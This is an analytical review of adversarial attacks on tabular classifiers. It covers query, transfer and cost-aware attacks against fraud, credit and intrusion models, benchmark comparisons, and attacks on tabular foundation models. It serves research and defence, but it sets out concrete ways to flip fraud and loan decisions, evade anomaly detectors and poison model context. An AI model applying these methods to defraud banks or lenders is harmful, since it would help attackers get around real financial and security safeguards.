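The Boundary attack combines a random sideways step with a small step towards the refused row. It keeps the new row only if the model still accepts it, and stops when the row is close enough or the iterations run out.

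HopSkipJump first bisects the line between the refused row and the accepted one. If the model refuses an income of 30,000 and accepts 50,000, HopSkipJump tries 40,000, then keeps halving the remaining gap. At the boundary, it tests many small random changes and averages their directions, counting accepted changes as positive and refused ones as negative. It steps in the average direction, which points into the accepted region, and bisects again. It repeats these steps until it reaches its iteration limit, keeping the latest accepted row.

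Both attacks have flipped the prediction once they have an accepted row, and they use later queries only to make the change smaller. A query limit would therefore leave the attacker with a larger change, which is easier to notice.

Published query counts can be misleading for the same reason. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 119,000 to 122,000 queries per row for HopSkipJump on two tables. The attack's standard schedule increases the number of random tests with the square root of the iteration number. The paper's settings, 500 initial tests and 50 iterations, lead to about 119,500 queries. The averages mostly reflect these settings and don't show how many queries a flip needs.

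### A label-only attack with near-perfect results

The attack in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the original row and tries random changes of increasing size until the label flips. It then bisects between the last row with the old label and the first with the new one until the gap is small. Next, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time and keeps each move that preserves the flip. It stops when no feature can move further or the row is close enough to the original.

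They tested seven trained models, including XGBoost and TabPFN, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic, Balance-Scale, TicTacToe | 100% | 3.3–7.6 |
| Forest cover | 95.4–97.6% | 10 |
| Credit card approval | 95.7–97.6% | 10 |

Kazoom and colleagues report a maximum of ten iterations, but one iteration can involve several queries, so this figure does not show that the attack needs few queries, as they claim. By their formula, the final stage alone may use as many queries as the number of features times the number of updates allowed for each. The attack also ranks features by their Shapley values, and estimating these takes further queries or access to the model.

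The success rates are hard to interpret because Kazoom and colleagues don't report how far the rows moved. Without a distance limit, any row with another label would count as a success. Two of the datasets also follow fixed rules that give the right answer for every row. In Balance-Scale, the scale tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance from the pivot. If an attack doubles the weight on the right and the scale would then tip right, a switch to that prediction is correct. Checking each flip against the rule would have separated errors from correct predictions.

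They also report 100% success against RoBERTa, a language model that had not been fine-tuned. The model was only 30% accurate on Titanic, a dataset with two classes, so the attack had few correct predictions to flip.

### Borrowing a surrogate's gradient

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the search against the surrogate on their computer and sends the target only the finished row. In each round, the version that Itzhakev and colleagues tested picks two features and a third correlated with them, changes all three along the surrogate's gradient, and keeps the altered row. It stops when the surrogate's prediction flips or it runs out of features it may change.

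They compared this with both boundary attacks on four kinds of tree ensemble. They attacked only rows that the target and surrogate had both classified correctly. The ranges in the table cover the four targets. In the last column, the attacker chose features that were important to a separately trained tree model.

| Table | Editable features | Boundary | HopSkipJump | Transfer, random features | Transfer, important features |
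|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 109 of 115 | 100% | 100% | 3–14% | 20–86% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 45 of 74 | 99–100% | 98–99% | 8–21% | 16–49% |
| Video quality | 9 of 23 | 66–83% | 50–68% | about 50% | about 50% |

The video results look suspiciously regular. Half of the attacked rows came from each class, so an attack that flipped every row of one class and none of the other would succeed on exactly 50% of them. If that happened, the attack would be useless for flipping rows of the other class.

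Transfer saves time as well as queries. Itzhakev and colleagues needed about 240 seconds to train the surrogate and the model that ranks features, then about 3 seconds per row. The query attacks took 518 seconds per row. For 100 rows, that is about nine minutes compared with more than 14 hours. However, the surrogate was trained on as much data as the target was, from the same source and with the same features, and few outsiders could obtain such data.

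### Low thresholds and locked fields

Fraud is rare, so fraud models usually give low scores and need low decision thresholds. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella and colleagues used German Credit as a stand-in for fraud data and trained an XGBoost model that rejected applicants scoring above 0.192. Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO (which estimates slopes from scores) all had a 0% success rate. The attack toolkit used a threshold of 0.5, so the attacks stopped at rows that the model still rejected.

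One applicant scored 0.275, which the toolkit would count as accepted. Given the real threshold, ZOO lowered the score to 0.127 by changing only the checking account status, from the dataset's code for a balance below 200 marks to its code for no account. With that threshold, all three attacks flipped the decisions for all 82 correctly rejected test applicants.

ZOO also needed a new loss function. With p as the probability of fraud and ν as a safety margin, the old and new versions are

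old: max(ln p − ln(1 − p), −ν)
new: max(p − 0.192, −ν).

With ν = 0, the old loss reaches its minimum once p falls to 0.5, and the new one only at 0.192.

Many of the altered values were still invalid, including 87% of those from HopSkipJump. Cartella and colleagues therefore rounded numbers and restored valid categories during the search, so the attack could test the corrected row. They also locked the four features they assumed an applicant can't edit. The success rate stayed at 100%.

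To make the changes harder for staff to notice, the researchers used a distance measure that gives little weight to changes in features that influence the model but that staff rarely check. They assumed that staff check 10 of the 20 features. Without this measure, the Boundary attack changed an average of 7.2 checked features per applicant. With the measure and the locked features, the average was 2.8. The ZOO attack changed about 1.9 in both cases.

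Cartella and colleagues then used a surrogate to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to an undisclosed production system. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six without human review. Six of 44 is 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%. The attack can work on a live system, but the sample is too small to estimate its success rate precisely.

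### Do attacked rows still fit together?

Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models to keep related features consistent. The models predict dependent features in the intensive care table, such as extreme blood pressure readings, from the patient's other values. After each change, the attack replaces these features with the predictions. This gives plausible values, but a predicted total debt, for example, could still differ from the sum of its parts.

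To check the results, they trained a separate anomaly detector on the real rows of each class and tested every altered row with the detector for the class the model now predicted. A survivor's altered row may look normal among the rows of other survivors but unusual among those of patients who died.

On the Twitter table, the query attacks changed about 103 features per row and the transfer attacks about seven. An isolation forest is a detector that flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest. It caught every successful Boundary attack on the Twitter table and 95–97% of those on the intensive care table. It caught only 20–30% of HopSkipJump attacks on the intensive care table and less than 30% of transfer attacks on important features.

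Combining these figures with the success rates changes the ranking of the attacks. On the intensive care table, Boundary flips nearly every row it attacks, but only about 3–5% of those rows would both flip and evade the isolation forest. For HopSkipJump the share is about 70–80%. The best transfer attack flipped 49% of the rows for one target, and at least a third of all the rows it attacked would both flip and evade the detector, with a single query each.

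The detector's false alarm rate on this table was between 3% and 4%. If one row in 1,000 were an attack, a 3% rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every attack. Reviewing those false alarms could cost more than the attacks.

Itzhakev and colleagues also checked whether any feature's contribution to the prediction fell outside the range for real rows of that class. On the video table, this check flagged 90% of the rows from one transfer attack that the ordinary detectors had almost entirely missed. But a row fails if even one feature's contribution is out of range, so some real new rows would fail too.

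### When the attacker's limit is money

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) argues that fraudsters care more about what a change costs than about hiding it. Its example is a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether switching to an iPhone is a small change, or whether the size of the change matters if the payment goes through.

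They define the cost c(x, x′) as the total price of changing row x into x′. The gain g(x′) is what the attacker receives if the attack succeeds, and the utility is the difference:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

A cost-bounded attacker accepts any flip within a fixed budget ε. A utility-bounded attacker accepts only flips whose utility is at least a margin τ, so it will spend more to flip the prediction for a $2,000 payment than for a $200 one.

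Kireev and colleagues don't require the original label to stay correct after the change. This makes sense for fraud, since a new email address doesn't make a stolen card legitimate. It makes less sense for credit, as in their home loan experiment, which lets applicants raise their income at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. Someone whose income really has risen may deserve the loan.

### A flip worth 100

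Suppose a fraudulent payment is worth 100 euros, and the bank blocks payments that score above 0.50. The fraudster can register a new email address for 10 euros, get another type of card for 20, or buy an old, trusted account for 140.

| Change | Cost | Fraud score | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | Blocked | – |
| New email | 10 | 0.70 | Blocked | – |
| New card | 20 | 0.65 | Blocked | – |
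| New email and card | 30 | 0.45 | Accepted | 70 |
| Old account | 140 | 0.40 | Accepted | −40 |

Both routes flip the prediction, but only the cheaper one makes a profit. Ranking them by the number of changed features would put the old account first, because it changes one feature and the cheaper route changes two.

Kireev and colleagues treat each feasible row as a point in a graph and connect rows that differ in one feature. At each step, their Universal Greedy search queries the model's score for every neighbour of the current row that is within budget. It moves to the neighbour whose score improves most per unit of cost and discards the others. The search stops when the prediction flips or no neighbour is within budget.

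If the fraudster only needs to break even (τ = 0), the budget is 100 euros, so the search excludes the old account. The email lowers the score by 0.010 per euro and the card by 0.0075, so the search changes the email first. Adding the card then flips the prediction at a total cost of 30 euros, after three queries.

### How many flips pay?

Kireev and colleagues tested the search on card payments, home loan applications and Twitter accounts. For payments, they priced a new device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a new card type at $20, and counted the payment amount as the attacker's gain. The table gives the share of correctly classified rows that the search flipped, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet.

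| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | At break-even or better | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Twitter accounts | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

A $10 budget can't cover a new card, so the search changed only the device type and email domain, which cost cents. This flipped the predictions for 45% of the payments. On Twitter, the search could flip the predictions for 87% of the accounts, but for only 22% without the attacker spending more than they gained. The 22% figure depends on an arbitrary choice to set the gain equal to the account's number of followers, which in effect values each follower at a dollar.

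An exhaustive search showed that the greedy search usually found the cheapest change that would flip the prediction. The median cost was the same for both searches. The greedy search's average cost was 1.8 times as high, and for a few rows its changes cost over 100 times the minimum. Some attacks that looked unprofitable may therefore have been possible at a lower cost.

The average profit on home loans was $400,000 to $600,000 because the full loan amount was counted as the gain. This measure fits a borrower who never intends to repay, but it overstates the profit of one who exaggerates to get a loan and then repays it.

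### Training against profitable changes

Kireev and colleagues also trained TabNet to resist these attacks. At each training step, a version of PGD searches for the change that most increases the model's error within a cost budget, and the model learns from the altered row. To make this search fast enough, the method allows partial changes of category at a proportional cost. The method needs gradients, so it can't train XGBoost.

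Cost-bounded training gives every row the same budget. Utility-bounded training gives each row a budget of g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. With τ = 0, a 100-euro payment gets a budget of 100 euros, so training includes the 30-euro route but not the 140-euro one.

A much simpler defence is to remove every feature that the attacker can change. This lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, so adversarial training offered no useful benefit there. Accuracy fell further on the payments data, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the home loan data, from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing would score about 50%.

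Cost-bounded training worked against attackers who stayed within the assumed budget. On payments, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was better. On home loans, profit-seeking attackers gained more utility against one cost-bounded model than against the undefended model. Utility-bounded training protected better against those attackers at the same accuracy, and about as well as cost-bounded training against attackers with a fixed budget.

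### Hidden scores, failed attempts and wrong prices

Universal Greedy needs scores to choose its next step. If the bank returns only decisions, the fraudster can still try rows from cheapest to most expensive. In the example above, this also finds the 30-euro route on the third query. But the home loan data have 28 editable features, and even one alternative value for each gives 2²⁸ combinations, or about 268 million. Hiding scores therefore protects a model much more when the attacker can change many features.

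The utility formula includes the price of the final row but not of the queries that led to it. In the example, the bank blocks the first two attempts. If each blocked payment costs the fraudster 40 euros because the bank cancels a card or closes an account, the total cost rises from 30 to 110 euros and the attack loses money. A rule that makes failed attempts expensive could protect the bank without changing the model. It would be less effective against a transfer attack, which needs only one attempt per row.

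An attacker can also spread a cost over several payments. An account that costs 140 euros but works for ten payments costs 14 euros per payment, so each payment earns the attacker 86 euros, more than the email-and-card route. Training a model only against changes that cost up to 100 euros leaves out this attack, because the account costs 140 euros upfront.

Kireev and colleagues took some prices from darknet markets and assumed others, without field evidence of what attackers pay. They point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not exact prices. For anything an attacker can reuse, a safe lower bound may be close to zero. If changes to a feature are treated as free, training against them teaches the model to ignore that feature, which loses about as much accuracy as removing it.

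## Comparative tests across models, datasets and defences

Most of the experiments so far test one attack or defence on tables its inventors chose. A benchmark fixes the tables, the attack and the scoring, so differences in results should come from the models or defences being compared.

### TabularBench

In *TabularBench* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested more than 200 neural models against the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which combines the gradient attack CAPGD with the evolutionary search MOEVA. They used the loan, phishing, botnet and intensive care tables from their earlier work and added a malware table of 17,584 programs. They also kept the earlier work's five architectures (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME), its L2 limit of 0.5 on changes to a row, and its rule that invalid rows count as failed attacks.

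The accuracies again cover only one class per table. They give the share of defaulters, phishing addresses, botnet connections, malicious programs or dying patients that a model flags, either without an attack (clean accuracy) or under one (robust accuracy). A defence can therefore look good because the model flags almost every row.

On the malware table, undefended models caught 93% to 99% of the malicious programs without an attack and 93% to 97% under attack. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust. But the table has 24,222 features, and the standard search runs for only 100 generations. On the botnet table, a search ten times as long cut one model's robust accuracy from 94% to zero. The high accuracy on malware may therefore be due to the limits of the attack as much as to the robustness of the models.

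### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training makes a model learn from attacked rows that keep their original labels. With θ as the model's weights, h as the model and ℓ as its error, the aim is

min over θ of the average, over training rows (x, y), of ( max over allowed δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ).

The training software attacks a batch of rows using the model's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the attacked rows. It computes new attacks for the next batch using the updated weights, because changes that caused errors under the old weights may no longer do so. Simonetto and colleagues train on a mixture of clean and attacked rows.

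A linear model shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender's risk score is 3 × card debt + 4 × total debt, with debts in units of 100,000 euros. Ignoring the rule that debts must add up, the worst change within an L2 limit of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. A defaulter is safe from a flip only if the score is more than 0.5 above the decision threshold, and a good borrower only if it is more than 0.5 below. Defaulters and good borrowers often have similar scores, so the model can't give both groups that margin. Reducing the weights on the two debts shrinks the margin needed but discards useful information. The alternative is to prioritise the margin for one class. A margin for defaulters means the lender catches more of them under attack but refuses more people who would have repaid.

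### What adversarial training gained and cost

The table shows seven of the 25 combinations of dataset and architecture. Each cell gives the percentage after standard training, then after adversarial training. The false alarm rate is the share of good borrowers, legitimate addresses or surviving patients that the model wrongly flags. It can be calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Simonetto and colleagues report for each model.

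| Dataset and model | Caught, no attack | Caught under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 37 → 39 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 38 → 45 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 36 → 6 |
| Phishing, VIME | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 7 → 8 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 |
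| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5 → 78.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 20 → 21 |

The defence helped RLN's loan model most, with the least harm to its normal performance. The attack flipped the prediction for every defaulter that the undefended model had caught, but the model trained to resist it still caught 63% of them, and its false alarm rate rose by only two points. TabNet has the best robust accuracy on phishing, at 91.8%, but it blocks 59% of legitimate addresses, which makes it unusable. Ranking by robust accuracy alone would put it above VIME, which is much more practical.

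Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy in five of the 25 combinations reported by Simonetto and colleagues, although they write that it improved robust accuracy in all cases. The largest drop was for STG on the loan dataset, where the adversarially trained model caught few defaulters even without an attack.

The intensive care results also explain a result from their earlier study, in which three of five models trained on attacked and synthetic rows kept 100% accuracy under CAA. *TabularBench* lists three models with the same training and the same perfect score, and all three predict death for every patient. The attack failed because these models almost certainly never predict survival for any row near a real one.

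### Adding synthetic rows

Simonetto and colleagues also tested whether more training data would help. They created synthetic rows with five neural generators, including CTGAN and TVAE, which learn to produce rows resembling the real ones, and with Cutmix, which randomly mixes half of the features of two rows from the same class. Each training batch contained as many synthetic rows as real ones.

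Without adversarial training, synthetic rows did little to improve the robust accuracy of most loan models. RLN's robust accuracy stayed at or below 0.5% with every generator. On the phishing dataset, CTGAN raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 8.9% to 25.3%, while another generator, GOGGLE, lowered it to 4.9%.

Combining adversarial training with synthetic data sometimes worked much better than either alone. Under attack, VIME's loan model caught 2.4% of defaulters after standard training and 10.4% after adversarial training. With synthetic rows from TVAE as well, it caught 66.1%, but the false alarm rate rose from 35% to 39%. No generator was best everywhere. Cutmix, the simplest, gave the most robust model in 7 of 20 combinations, and training without synthetic rows was best in 4.

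Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CTGAN is the best choice for clean performance on every table. They again measure clean performance as the share of one class that the model catches. Adding CTGAN rows raised that share from 66% to 83% for STG's loan model, but the model then got only half of all loans right. In 18 of the 20 comparisons under standard training, adding CTGAN rows lowered AUC, which takes both classes into account and doesn't depend on the decision threshold. CTGAN mostly made the models flag more rows, without making them better at separating the classes.

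### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

After standard training, clean accuracy barely predicted robustness. On the four datasets other than malware, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 and was never statistically significant. After adversarial training, it ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Simonetto and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarially trained models with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust.

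Much of the increase is arithmetic, because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − s), where s is the attack's success rate on correct predictions. If training makes s small for every model, robust accuracy will closely follow clean accuracy. A few failed models can strengthen the correlation further. The correlation is 1.00 on the botnet table, which includes two TabNet models that catch 0.2% and 1.5% of botnet connections and so come last on both measures. Without those two models, it is about 0.5.

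For undefended models, robustness to an attack that ignored the tables' rules was an unreliable guide to robustness against one that obeyed them, though it was a better guide on some tables. The correlation between the two was 0.46 on phishing and 0.62 on intensive care, but only 0.15 on loans and 0.22 on the botnet table. The attack that ignored the rules left RLN's phishing model with a robust accuracy of 90.1%, while the one that obeyed them cut it to 10.8%. On loans, the attack that ignored the rules flipped none of RLN's correct predictions with a valid row, and the other flipped all of them. An evaluator who runs a standard image attack and then discards the impossible rows could easily mistake a very weak model for a strong one.

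### TabAttackBench: effective or hard to notice

*TabAttackBench* (He and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks rather than defences. It uses 11 datasets, three with categorical features and eight purely numerical, and four models: logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers. Three attacks limit the largest change in any feature: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the original row instead of a random point near it. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, search for small L2 changes. The benchmark has no feasibility rules or tree ensembles.

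He et al. used four measures of how noticeable the changes were, with lower values meaning a less noticeable attack. Proximity is the L2 distance from the original row, and sparsity is the share of features changed. Deviation is the share of altered rows that a Mahalanobis distance test marks as outliers. Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, so changes to features that vary little count for more.

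On Adult, the census table, the attacks fell into clear groups:

| Attack | L2 distance | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.00–0.13 | 14–34% |
| DeepFool | 0.30–0.41 | 20–46% |
| Fast gradient sign, BIM, PGD | 0.64–4.42 | About 100% |

The attacks in the last row were generally the most successful, but they could change every feature by 30% of its range. The rows PGD produced were especially unrealistic. Adult has eight categorical features encoded as 99 one-hot columns. Changing all eight categories would alter 16 columns (16%), but PGD altered about half, so most of its rows can't describe a real person.

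He and colleagues combine the four measures into one score and plot it against the attack success rate. They use Gaussian noise to set the cutoffs. An attack counts as effective if its success rate is above the highest rate for noise (65.9%), and as imperceptible if its score is below the lowest score for noise. DeepFool most often met both conditions. Carlini and Wagner's changes were always small but often failed to flip the prediction. The other three attacks were effective but easy to notice.

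He and colleagues use a harmonic mean for the combined score so that a poor result on any one measure has a visible effect. But low values affect a harmonic mean most, and low values are good here, so one excellent result can hide three bad ones. On the particle physics table HIGGS, the fast gradient sign method typically moves a row by about 0.22, changes nearly all its features, makes it an outlier and has a sensitivity of at most 0.03. After the benchmark's logarithmic scaling, the ordinary average of these values is about 0.40, but the harmonic mean is about 0.10, and the attack appears subtle only because of its low sensitivity.

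A failed attack can also score well on measures of subtlety. Against logistic regression on two datasets, the Carlini and Wagner attack changed no features. Its average distance on one of them, phoneme, was zero, which He and colleagues describe as exceptional proximity. Distances are comparable only if they are measured on rows where the attack succeeded.

An attack's settings can easily affect a ranking. On the MiniBooNE physics table, BIM's success rate against one of the transformers fell from 100% to about 40% as its budget grew. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the model can't be safer at the larger budget. When He and colleagues cut BIM's step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the decline disappeared.

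### Attacking tabular foundation models

*TabularBench* left out tabular foundation models, which receive labelled rows, called the context, at prediction time. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA against two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the loan, phishing and intensive care tables. The other two tables exceed these models' limit of 500 features. The attacker could see the model's weights and its context of up to 10,000 rows, but could change only the row to be predicted.

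Each cell shows the percentage of defaulters, phishing addresses or dying patients that the model identified, first with no attack, then after CAPGD, then after the full CAA. CAPGD doesn't apply to tree ensembles.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
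| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |

The foundation models are more vulnerable than STG but about as vulnerable as XGBoost, although Djilani and colleagues conclude that they are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. CAA flipped 85% of the correct predictions of both TabPFNv2 and XGBoost on loans, and 56% for both on intensive care. On phishing, it flipped slightly fewer for the foundation models than for XGBoost.

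On phishing, whether TabICL looks safer than TabPFNv2 depends on the attack. Under CAPGD its robust accuracy is much higher, at 82.9% against 47.6%, but after the evolutionary search it is slightly lower. When Djilani and colleagues raised the number of generations in that search from 50 to 200, both models' robust accuracy on phishing fell by more than half. The table's figures come from 100 generations, so they are too high.

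### Transferring attacked rows to tree ensembles

An attacker could also use a foundation model as a surrogate, which is convenient because it needs only some labelled rows and no training. Djilani and colleagues took the rows that CAA had built against each model and submitted them to the other models. The table shows the percentage of defaulters or phishing addresses that two tree ensembles still detected.

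| Rows built against | Loans, forest | Loans, XGBoost | Phishing, forest | Phishing, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| The target itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 16.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 |
| TabTransformer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 79.9 | 46.6 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 |

Rows built against TabPFNv2 roughly halved the share of defaulters that each of the two tree ensembles caught. On the intensive care data, rows built against TabICL cut the forest's accuracy from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. Foundation models are therefore usable surrogates, but not consistently the best, since VIME was far more effective on the loan data. The forest resisted every surrogate fairly well on the phishing data.

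VIME's loan rows also show a weakness in the direct attack. They reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while CAA reduced it only to 27.5% when it attacked the forest itself. The forest had looked like the safest tree model on loans because CAA's search missed many possible flips.

The attacker doesn't need the target's exact context. When Djilani and colleagues gave the surrogate a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same data, the resulting adversarial rows worked better against the target than rows built with the target's own context. On the intensive care data, the two kinds of rows worked about equally well. Keeping the context secret would therefore give little protection against an attacker with access to similar records.

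### Defending a model through its context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. One adapts adversarial training to foundation models by adjusting their weights, and it helped little. The other leaves the weights alone and changes the context. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context rows into groups and set one group aside.
2. Use the remaining groups as the context and attack the rows in the group set aside.
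3. Put the attacked rows back into the context with their original, correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next group, so that later attacks face a context that already contains attacked rows.

After several rounds, the model predicts from adversarial rows with correct labels. Each new attack starts from the clean version of a row to keep the changes small. The defence allows an L2 change of up to 0.3, while the attacker in the final test may use up to 0.5.

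On loans, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Djilani and colleagues note that adversarially trained conventional models do better and cite 81.5% for STG. That is very close to the 81.2% that *TabularBench* reports for an STG model trained on attacked and CTGAN rows. If both figures come from the same model, that model also rejects about 58% of the borrowers who would have repaid. The 41.2%, like the 81.5%, covers only defaulters, so a lender would need to know the false alarm rate before using either defence.

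### What the models rely on

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such a defence could work. It studies TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification datasets. The three models have almost the same average accuracy, between 85% and 86%, but reach their predictions differently.

TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote over the labels of its context rows. In its ninth layer, a few context rows receive most of the attention, the weights that determine how much each row contributes. A vote over those rows' labels using these weights closely matches the model's probabilities, though less closely when there are many classes. When Biloš and colleagues made the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the context rows of each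 class and chooses the class with the nearest average.

If TabPFNv2 predicts by a vote among its context rows, an attacked row flips when it moves towards influential context rows of the wrong class. Attacked rows with correct labels in the context could outweigh those rows. This is an inference from the two studies, and neither tests it directly. An auditor could also check the labels of the influential rows, because if one is wrong, the flip may come from a data error.

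Biloš and colleagues designed perturbations that target each mechanism. Hub poisoning corrupts TabPFNv2's vote by flipping the labels of the context rows that receive the most attention. Rank warp distorts the distances that TabICLv2's averages depend on. They report that these two perturbations affect the foundation models differently from baseline models refitted to the same altered data. If a distortion keeps each feature's values in the same order, a refitted tree ensemble should give nearly the same predictions, because its splits depend mainly on order. These tests alter the data a model learns from, so they are weaker evidence about single-row attacks. A poor result means the model is sensitive to its context, but an applicant who controls only one row may be unable to exploit that.

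### Separating attack from fragility

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) ran a random-noise control alongside every attack. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two tables of network traffic. CIC-IDS2017 contains normal connections and several kinds of attack, and N-BaIoT contains normal and botnet traffic from connected household devices. They removed duplicate rows, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and any feature that could correctly classify more than 97% of rows by itself. This left 75 features in CIC-IDS2017 and 114 in N-BaIoT. They trained each model on 2,000 rows, half from each class, and averaged the results over five trials with 1,000 test rows each.

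For every model, they trained a neural surrogate to imitate its probabilities. They ran 50 gradient steps against the surrogate and submitted the resulting rows to the real model. The budget ε limits the change in each feature, measured in standard deviations. The control adds a random number between −ε and ε to every feature instead. Both versions keep each feature within the range observed in the attacked sample. With only rows that the model had classified correctly in the count,

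gap = share flipped by the attack − share flipped by noise.

| Dataset and model | Smallest budget reported | Gap | Largest budget reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, TabICL | 0.05 | 0.351 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| N-BaIoT, TabICL | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.514 |
| N-BaIoT, XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.520 | 0.50 | 0.386 |

On CIC-IDS2017, a directed attack on TabICL flips far more rows than noise does at the smallest budget. At a budget of 0.50, noise flips nearly as many rows as the attack. Nassiri and colleagues interpret the high success rate at that budget as general fragility. On N-BaIoT, by contrast, the attack does no better than noise at 0.05 but far better at 0.50.

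For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at a budget of 0.50, the attack flipped 64.7% of the rows and noise flipped 26.1%, about 40% as many. The gap between them was larger at 0.10, so the bigger budget raised noise's flip rate more than the attack's. TabPFN-2.5's largest gaps were 0.380 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.543 on N-BaIoT.

All the models gave the same prediction when they scored an unchanged row twice, so randomness in the models didn't cause any of the flips. The surrogates agreed with their targets on 98% to 99% of clean rows, so a poor surrogate is unlikely to explain a small gap, although they may agree less often on altered rows.

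A small gap between the shares of rows flipped by the attack and by random noise doesn't mean that a model is secure. If noise flips most rows, an attacker can submit random variations without a surrogate model or gradients, and ordinary measurement errors might cause flips too. A large gap means that the attacker needs some knowledge of the model, and limits on queries may then help. Both shares are needed to tell these situations apart, since a gap of zero could also mean that neither the attack nor the noise flipped anything.

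The control is also a little weaker than "equal-budget" suggests, because the attack can change every feature by the full ε, while random noise between −ε and ε usually changes each one by less. With 75 features and a budget of 0.50, the largest possible L2 change is 4.3, but the noise typically produces a change of about 2.5. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the size of the change rather than its direction. Noise that moved every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random, would be a fairer comparison.

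The figures also combine flips in both directions, although an intruder gains only when malicious traffic passes as normal. Not every altered row would correspond to traffic that someone could send, because the attack could change any feature, including totals and averages that depend on one another, without keeping them consistent. Nassiri and colleagues therefore describe the results as evidence about the models and leave open whether a real intruder could exploit them. In the same study, someone who could instead poison the context with ten altered rows out of 2,000 gained near-total control over chosen predictions of both foundation models.

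### Why the rankings cannot be merged

It would be convenient to combine these benchmarks into one list of models from most to least robust. But they measure different things:

| Benchmark | Rows counted | Limit on the change | Feasibility rules | Attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues, Djilani and colleagues | One class | L2 of 0.5 | Yes | Gradients and scores |
| He and colleagues | All test rows, even if already wrong | L∞ of 0.3 of the range, or a small L2 change | No | Gradients |
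| Nassiri and colleagues | Both classes, correct rows only | L∞ of 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations | No | Scores, through a surrogate |

The choice of rows alone can change the result. Djilani and colleagues' random forest caught 49.3% of dying patients before the attack and 11.0% afterwards, which is its robust accuracy on those patients. The attack's success rate is 78% if it is calculated only on the patients the forest caught before the attack. It is 89% if every wrong prediction counts as a success, including those that were already wrong, as in *TabAttackBench*.

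The limits can't be converted into one another. In a table with 28 features, an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 1.59, more than three times the limit in *TabularBench*. Converting from standard deviations to ranges requires a separate factor for each feature, because the relationship between the two depends on how the feature's values are spread. A skewed feature such as income can have a standard deviation that is only a tiny part of its range.

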